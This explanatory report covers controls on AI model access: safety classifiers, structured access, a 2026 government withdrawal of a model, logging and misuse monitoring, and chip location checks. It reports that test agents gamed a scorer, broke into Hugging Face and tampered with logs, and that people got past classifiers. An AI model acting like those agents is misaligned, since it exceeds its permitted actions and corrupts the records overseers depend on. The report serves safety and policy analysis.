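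| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Requests refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The cost saving is the firmest of these results. If the earlier design in the table has the same 23.7% overhead as the 2025 version, the newest filter adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the earlier design refused only 0.073% of requests when Cunningham and colleagues ran it themselves. Their figures count all refusals, including justified ones, so the share of requests refused by mistake may be lower.

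The evidence on robustness is weaker. At the earlier design's rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 requests. If each request had an equal and independent chance of success, they would have found at most one about 12% of the time. The newest system is probably stronger than the earlier design, but these numbers can't show that it is stronger than the two-stage system without a probe.

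In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme did find such methods for the two-stage system without a probe, though Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort. The team also replayed about 7,000 older attempts, of which about 1.4% succeeded against the probe alone and fewer against the probe and classifier together. The people who wrote those attempts could not adapt them to the new filter, so a determined attacker might do better.

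A filter for weapons questions can be narrow because few customers ask about nerve agents. Looking for security flaws is an ordinary part of programming, so a cautious filter there blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Fortune (2026) reported the company's early estimate that at most 5% of sessions were passed to a weaker model.

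### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, called this way of offering a model "structured access". AI researchers at the time were debating which results to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane thought this choice was too crude because a model's weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the model in certain ways without giving them the weights.

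DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft, illustrates the trouble with partial publication. Its developers worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose. Withholding a different part would not have limited users to good uses. OpenAI could draw finer distinctions with GPT-3 because it kept the model on its own servers. It allowed customers to extract keywords from a passage, prohibited spam, and decided case by case whether to allow social media posts.

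Structured access combines two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls keep customers from escaping those limits by altering the model or building another version. Use controls accomplish little without the second set, because a customer who holds the weights can run the model without the provider's filters.

A developer that keeps the weights can also correct its own mistakes. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it could not yet separate dangerous research from homework and medical questions well enough. It then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, this change sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, though requests about virology, toxicology and molecular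 design still went there. Customers didn't have to install anything to get the change. With an open-weight model, people can keep using the old version after the developer publishes an improved one.

Anthropic relaxed its cybersecurity filters later in the year, with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction comes from the company's decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked, rather than from more accurate filters.

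Anthropic applies different filters for vetted customers. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. For the 5.1 versions, it planned to give access through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. A biologist admitted to the second programme can use the model for professional research while the filters on other subjects stay in place. Checking identity lets the developer distinguish requests that no text classifier could, since the same question about a virus may be legitimate from one laboratory and alarming from an unknown account.

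### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used Anthropic's control over its servers to cut off everyone's access to a model. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the background. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, which stated that it created no mandatory licensing of new models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

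Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive. The directive required it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Many customers used the models through other companies' data centres, and LBC reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

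The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, it found that many less capable ones could identify the vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the demonstration code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The government did not publish the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out, so outsiders couldn't compare the two accounts.

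Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which MeriTalk described as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

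Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, telling officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, and supplying computing power for government tests.

The case is strong evidence that a provider can withdraw a hosted model quickly and everywhere. It is also evidence that ordinary accounts identify people poorly. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but the only method Anthropic trusted was to cut off everyone. Whether the withdrawal prevented any harm is unknown. If Anthropic's tests were right, it prevented little, because anyone who wanted the same help could get it from another model.

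The legal basis was doubtful too. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, it is a stretch to apply the export rules to access to a hosted model. A Biden administration rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

OpenAI also delayed a release that month. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners. By 8 July the government had approved a broad release. Developers often stage a release to find faults while few people are using the model, but in this case the government requested the staged release and knew who the first users were.

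### Between an API and a download

Customers often want more than answers from a fixed model, and each further kind of access takes some control from the developer.

| What the customer gets | Who runs the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a fixed model | The developer | Filter, suspend, change or withdraw |
| A version adapted to the customer's data | The developer | The same, but the model's own refusals may weaken |
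| The model through another company's cloud | The cloud company | Change or withdraw it with that company's cooperation |
| A protected copy on the customer's computers | The customer | Require a key or let a licence expire |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone | Set licence terms and publish newer versions |

The second row describes fine-tuning, in which a developer continues the model's training on examples the customer supplies. Shevlane expected developers to vet such changes before making them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which researchers cheaply undid the safety training of a closed model through its provider's own fine-tuning service. So keeping the weights on a server doesn't guarantee that the developer controls how the model is modified. A filter that runs separately from the model should remain more effective after fine-tuning than the model's trained refusals,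 though a probe might need recalibrating because it depends on the model's internal numbers, which fine-tuning can change.

Some customers need to run the model on their own hardware. A self-driving car, for example, can't rely on an internet connection. The developer can encrypt the weights so that they work only with a secret key, or issue a licence that expires. Shevlane calls this an "uphill struggle" because the customer controls the machine the software runs on.

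Under other arrangements, customers keep the records while the developer keeps the model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system in which business customers store their data in cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Anthropic can still filter requests and withdraw the model.

### Power over access, and outside research

API-only access lets a company decide who may use a powerful technology and for what, and its reasons may be commercial. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic announced that it would make the model less effective for people developing competing models, and would do so without telling them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect only about 0.03% of traffic, but a researcher who gets a poor answer can't know whether the model is weak or the company has weakened it for her, a problem she would not have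 with a copy of the weights.

Shevlane anticipated the complaint about research and proposed that outside researchers could send the developer a tool for examining the model's inner workings, which the developer would run before returning the results. Approved researchers might get deeper access if they promised not to share details that would help someone rebuild the model. These arrangements would recover part of what open weights offer, but the developer would still choose the researchers unless, as Shevlane suggests, a government required it to admit them.

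Shevlane questions whether releasing a model's weights would spread power. People who download a model can use it freely, but they gain no say in how others use it. He compares AI with handcuffs. If shops sold them to everyone, police officers would still benefit most, because the law allows them to make arrests. Many AI systems, such as software for monitoring employees, would likewise mainly help people who already have authority. This is a good reply to the claim that open release automatically makes power more equal. It doesn't show that a company should hold the power instead, and Shevlane doesn't argue that. He would put decisions about access under public regulation, or give them to a shared body that hosts many developers' models.

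*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes this objection on behalf of countries that can't train their own models. According to the paper, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. It argues that restricting open weights would leave the others dependent on a few foreign providers or push their people towards unsupervised tools. For the second possibility, it cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. That shows employees ignoring their employers' rules, but it doesn't show that API-only access drives people to open models. The worry about dependence has better support, because in June 2026 customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 in one evening by order of a government that most of them had no part in electing.

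The same episode complicates Shevlane's answer, because the government did step in and critics found it no more accountable than the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "arbitrary" and suggested that the administration might be punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military uses of Claude. The libertarian R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), by Adam Thierer, raised a similar concern about "politically unfavored actors." Adam Conner, writing for the progressive Center for American Progress, imagined a president secretly giving one party's campaign early access to a new model and denying it to the other's.

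Conner accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to set the conditions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. In August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework for new models that the June executive order called for. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not released the text, and that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered.

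## What do logging and usage monitoring detect?

An API filter checks one request and its answer at a time, so it can miss misuse that is spread across conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might have a legitimate reason to ask either question. The provider needs a record of the earlier conversation to notice that the same customer asked both.

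Logging means keeping records of requests, outputs and account behaviour. Usage monitoring means analysing them to detect misuse. A company can log without monitoring, but then its records help only after someone has noticed the harm.

### What a useful record contains

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on Europe's logging rules, lists what logs usually hold: inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. To investigate misuse, a provider also needs to know which account sent each request.

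The logged request and output show what a customer asked for and received. Timestamps let investigators put events in order and compare them with a victim's records of a break-in. The account connects a request with others from the same customer, and often with a payment card and a network address. Tool calls are the model's instructions to other software, such as a web browser or a command line. Logging them matters most with agents, models that carry out a task in many steps, because an agent can break into a computer without writing anything alarming to its user. Providers also change their models often, so investigators need to know which version gave an answer if they want to reproduce it.

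The paper argues that such logs are still inadequate when people and AI systems share a task, because many failures come from confusion over who should check what. For example, a log might show that a doctor approved a model's recommendation after two seconds, but not whether she had looked at the scan.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrates how much investigators can reconstruct from records. Agents being tested on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they developed a way to cheat that worked throughout the test, and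 they then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to understand how the scorer worked.

One agent's transcript could not show how many others took part, so the investigators had to compare many records. Some of those records were unreliable. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, and according to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Investigators therefore need some records from machines that the agents can't write to. The Decoder reported that METR has urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

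### How long companies keep records, and who reads them

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. The logs can contain requests, answers and classifier results.

For people who use Claude on a personal plan, how long Anthropic keeps a conversation depends partly on what its classifiers find. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes deleted conversations from its storage within 30 days. If automated systems flag a conversation as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. For as long as five years, staff could see that a classifier had flagged somebody but could no longer read the conversation to check whether the flag was right.

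Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has also stored requests to its most capable models, and the answers, for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had previously ruled out storage. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the attacks it hopes to find this way. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one request in the hope that one gets past the filters, and a spying or extortion campaign may become visible only across many requests. Anthropic says that staff can't read the records by default, but that a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, for example after an automated flag. It also says that the system logs every access in a form the reviewers can't alter.

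A month of records also allows searches of past activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a search through 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states. The search found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But if someone asked one innocuous question every six weeks, a 30-day record would never contain more than one of them.

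### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or border control, and AI in some products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

*Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is on the market and in use. The article specifies the logs' contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for known faces in camera footage. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

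Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. BAUER GROUP's compliance guide *Record-Keeping* notes that Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates. Logs often contain personal data, and the amended Act leaves EU privacy law in force (text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

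None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for sensitive uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

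Even when these duties apply, they will differ from the monitoring that AI companies now do voluntarily. The Act's logs are meant to make a system traceable, for instance to find out why a recruitment tool rejected an applicant, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI search their records for customers who misuse a model. Article 12 doesn't require anyone to look for criminals in the logs. A general chatbot also doesn't become high-risk just because a criminal could ask it for malware, since the classification depends largely on the system's intended purpose.

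EU law comes closer to requiring usage monitoring in one narrow area. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union lists abuse detection as one possible safeguard, and suggests that providers who keep control of a system, such as through a web interface, could track and report misuse. The EU's AI Office can also order companies under its direct supervision to keep data it needs to check compliance, and can fine those that don't comply with the order.

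### From an automated flag to a ban

In May 2026, in a case that illustrates the usual steps, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system. Knowledge of such mutations could help vaccine research or help someone make the virus more dangerous. Staff reviewed the flag and noticed that the application presented the researchers as civilians, although the work was to take place at a military institute.

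They then looked for related accounts and found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent their traffic through the United States to hide its origin. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the operator had access again within days.

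Besides classifiers, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources among its ways of finding suspicious activity. Investigators can group accounts by features they share. In a case involving research on the smallpox family of viruses, they traced an account's logins to proxy servers that a banned network of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so investigators can ban an account without identifying the person who used it.

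Investigators also have to decide which accounts are most dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a score that Anthropic uses for hackers. It gives up to 35 points for the threat an actor poses (including intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection), up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. A spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored the full 100, though it used 30 distinct hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. A monitor that only counted techniques would have ranked its operators far too low. They stood out because they had an agent carry out one stage of the attack after another with little human direction.

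### Why most alarms can be false

Harmful conversations are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations with a model are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones.

true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

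share of alarms that are true = 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

If the company banned everyone the detector flagged, it would ban about 100 innocent customers for each guilty one. Reviewing each alarm for five minutes would take about 840 hours, or 21 weeks for one full-time employee. The detector is still very useful, because about one in 100 alarms is a harmful conversation, compared with one in 100,000 conversations picked at random. In this example, catching every harmful conversation would add only one true alarm, while halving the false-alarm rate would spare reviewers 5,000 harmless conversations.

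Grouping by account can help much more. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts, ten from each, and false alarms occur at random. The company could review an account only after it has two or three flags.

| Flags needed for a review | Innocent accounts reviewed | Found if 10 accounts each have 10 harmful conversations | Found if 100 accounts each have 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
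| One | About 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 99 of 100 |
| Two | About 45 | 10 of 10 | About 1 of 100 |
| Three | Probably none | 10 of 10 | Probably none |

Waiting for a second flag removes nearly all the false alarms and still catches everyone who uses the same account repeatedly. It misses almost everyone who opens a new account for each harmful request, unless investigators can link the accounts. The table's figures also depend on the assumption that errors are random. A professional who tests companies' defences might trigger the detector every day, so real monitoring would flag more innocent accounts repeatedly than the table suggests.

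### Clio: looking for patterns without reading conversations

Classifiers are designed to detect misuse that somebody has already thought of. In 2024, Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for finding out what people do with Claude when nobody knows in advance what to search for. As Willison (2024) explains in *Clio*, Claude summarises users' conversations, the system puts similar ones into clusters, and Claude helps to analyse the clusters. The system is designed to filter out private details long before a person sees the results. For example, an analyst might learn that many people are asking for fake product reviews, without reading any of their messages.

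Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used Clio to find coordinated abuse, to look for unexpected problems at sensitive times, such as the launch of a new capability or a major world event, and to improve Anthropic's other monitoring. *What LLM Users Want*, an article about the research, reports that a large number of users had found ways around the safety classifier for sexual role-play. Clio also revealed clusters of conversations that the classifier had wrongly flagged or wrongly let through. This check is valuable because a classifier's own alarms don't include the conversations it missed.

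Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that Clio omits private details when Anthropic uses it for research or to study overall usage. To stop a particular abuser, however, staff have to trace a pattern back to the accounts behind it. A system that reports broad patterns is also better suited to detecting common behaviour than to detecting a single person with an unusual plan.

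Even common misuse can look innocent in a summary. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app. No single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it, so a summary of one conversation might well have described harmless flirting.

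### What developers have caught

Anthropic has published several reports on misuse since March 2025. The September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and propaganda. One group, whose activity Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it.

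The largest numbers concern distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic detected the operation through monitoring but had trouble stopping it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see its competitors, and outsiders can't check the attribution without the underlying records.

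Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had sought help writing malware, while only 6.5% had used the model to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The share of actors with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

That rise may reflect a change in hackers' behaviour, and their requests did shift somewhat towards work inside networks they had already entered. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at recognising serious intrusions, their share among banned accounts would rise even if hackers behaved as before. The sample also included only accounts with enough detail about the hackers' methods, which would tend to leave out people who revealed little.

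The September report has a similar limitation. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so their proportions can't be generalized to all misuse. Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of distillation. Strong filters are a plausible reason. A researcher working on bird flu, for example, used the older Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards. But Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the period ended, Mythos was open only to selected partners, and monitoring could have missed attacks.

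Nuclear inspectors can calculate how often they would miss the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, because they know roughly how large their measurement errors are. An AI provider can't calculate how often it misses misuse, because nobody knows how many harmful conversations took place. It could estimate this by having testers plant harmful conversations and counting how many the monitors find, though real attackers may behave differently.

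It could also compare two independent detection methods. Suppose one method finds 60 abusive accounts, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second method found half of the accounts on the first list, so it probably finds about half of all abusive accounts, which suggests a total of about 100. Together the methods found 80, so about 20 remain undetected. If both methods tend to miss the same careful attackers, the true number is higher.

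### Customers whose records the provider doesn't keep

Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. OpenAI offers it to API customers it has approved, who are then responsible for making sure their own users follow the rules. Filters can still examine each request as it arrives, but until recently OpenAI's checks for these customers assessed every interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Those checks could not have connected the two conversations in Houze's example.

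The platform in the chikungunya case exploited this gap by using a zero-retention service to hide the content of its requests. After the bans, its users still reached Claude through partners with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic responded to the general problem by requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models. According to Axios, the company predicted that the decision would be "unpopular with customers" and could hurt its business if competitors did not follow.

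OpenAI took a different approach with Private Safety Processing, which it announced in August 2026. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation even after an alarm, but the customer can share it to appeal.

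This protects confidential data much better than ordinary logs do, but it makes false alarms harder to resolve. If only one alarm in 100 is true, as in the example above, staff need to know what happened before they ban anyone. An innocent customer has a reason to share the conversation, but may refuse if it contains a client's secrets, and staff can't distinguish that refusal from a guilty customer's.

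The two companies' policies have since become more alike. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary zero-retention option for some businesses while the company introduces its own system of customer-held records. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models. Depending on the arrangement, it can then store their content in encrypted form without human review, or store and read classifier-flagged content to investigate severe risks.

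### Misuse that no single company can see

Even a provider with complete records sees only what people do on its own service. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. When Claude refused a request, the platform in the chikungunya case automatically sent it to a competitor's model. Claude's logs might show only the refusal, as if the user had given up.

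The person who holds an account is not always the person writing the requests. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the provider, their requests would have appeared to come from the company whose key they had stolen. Anthropic also found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model.

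Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they find, and Anthropic says it gave other AI companies the relevant details in both the dating-app and chikungunya cases. But a company must first notice part of the operation, and strict privacy rules limit how much detail it can pass on. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no record with any provider, so someone would have to monitor those computers to detect what they do.

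## Can an AI chip show where it is?

AI chips offer one way to monitor computers outside a provider's control. Engineers have proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or attached to a chip that report, prove or limit how or where people use it. The least ambitious proposal would show only roughly where the chip is. It couldn't show what a model is doing, but a government could learn from it that a chip may have gone to a country where its seller wasn't allowed to send it.

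The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has no dependable way to learn where a chip ends up after the sale. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips that American companies sell abroad. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it could be diverted at each sale.

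### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip exports at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that the figure is very uncertain. Indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and adding up the chips in those cases gives a minimum. The research groups Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security built statistical models on those cases to estimate the total.

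The models depend on an estimate of the share of smuggling that goes undetected, and Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether that share is 50% or 90%. If the known cases involved 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 at 50% and 500,000 at 90%.

Individual cases are easier to establish. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips in question, as saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At the time, vendors in a Shenzhen market were openly selling Nvidia's controlled H100 chips. Mollman's *Jensen Huang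 meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls.

China has also obtained chips in a way that location checks would not have caught. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions the allegation that Huawei, a Chinese technology company, used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei designs its own AI chips, so no American designer could have put a location check in them.

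### Measuring distance by delay

The leading proposal is ping-based location verification. A "ping" is a short message sent to get a reply. A landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce, and measures how long the exchange took. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

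Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back:

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, because even the island province of Hainan is about 2,000 km away. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre.

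| Round trip to a landmark in Singapore | Greatest possible distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | Singapore or just across the border in Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | Much of Malaysia or western Indonesia, but not mainland China |
| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Singapore, Shenzhen or anywhere else within that distance |

The last row shows why a long delay proves little about where the chip is. The chip may be far away, it may be nearby on a congested network with indirect cable routes, or its owner may have added delay deliberately. But a short delay is good evidence that the chip is near, because nobody can make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows.

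For export controls, this asymmetry is tolerable. An honest owner in Singapore wants to prove that the chip is nearby and so has good reason to give it a fast connection, while a smuggler in Shenzhen has no way to produce a fast reply. Officials can therefore ask owners for a quick reply to some landmark and follow up with questions if none comes. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, separates this task from the harder one of finding a chip that could be anywhere. According to the paper, the simpler check is worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while the general problem still needs research.

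With several landmarks, a verifier can draw a circle around each and see where the circles overlap. IAPS estimates the precision of this approach at 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the network. CSET's figure is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 32 km and back, so at that precision even the time the chip spends calculating its signature affects the location estimate.

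The landmarks also have to be in the right places. Singapore is about 2,200 km from Hanoi, so a chip in Hanoi needs at least 22 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, and a circle of that radius around Singapore also includes Hainan, in China. Only a landmark much nearer to Hanoi could show that the chip is outside China. If that landmark is 100 km from the Chinese border, the reply has to arrive within 1 millisecond to exclude China. IAPS suggests using servers in data centres that belong to cloud or telecommunications companies. Someone has to keep those servers secure, because an attacker who controls a landmark can fake the measurements.

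IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, probably with no new hardware in the chips. That is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that a single smuggling scheme can involve. However, the estimate dates from 2024 and covers taking measurements but not investigating suspicious ones.

### How a smuggler could fake a location

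Suppose a smuggler keeps a chip in Shenzhen and an ordinary computer in Singapore. The computer can pass the landmark's random number to Shenzhen and send back the chip's signature, but the detour takes at least 26 milliseconds, and the landmark will detect the delay. If the smuggler has extracted the chip's secret key, though, the computer can sign the number itself and answer almost at once. The landmark would then measure the distance to the computer quite accurately, and the chip would appear to be in Singapore.

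So the key has to stay inside the chip, in circuits that ordinary software can't read. Each chip also needs a different key, because otherwise someone who stole one key could answer in place of any chip of that model.

A fast private connection can also make a chip seem closer than it is if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. IAPS describes the use of "dark fibre", spare cable that carries no other traffic, on which signals travel at close to the physical limit. Suppose the verifier has found that ordinary internet traffic covers only half the theoretical distance, and so treats a reply within 30 milliseconds as proof that the chip is within 1,500 km. A chip in Shenzhen with a private line could reply in under 30 milliseconds and pass. Always calculating with the theoretical speed avoids this mistake but produces larger circles, so the verifier needs more landmarks. Radio signals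 are faster still, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean only that the chip is within 1,500 km. In the Singapore example, that is still enough to exclude mainland China.

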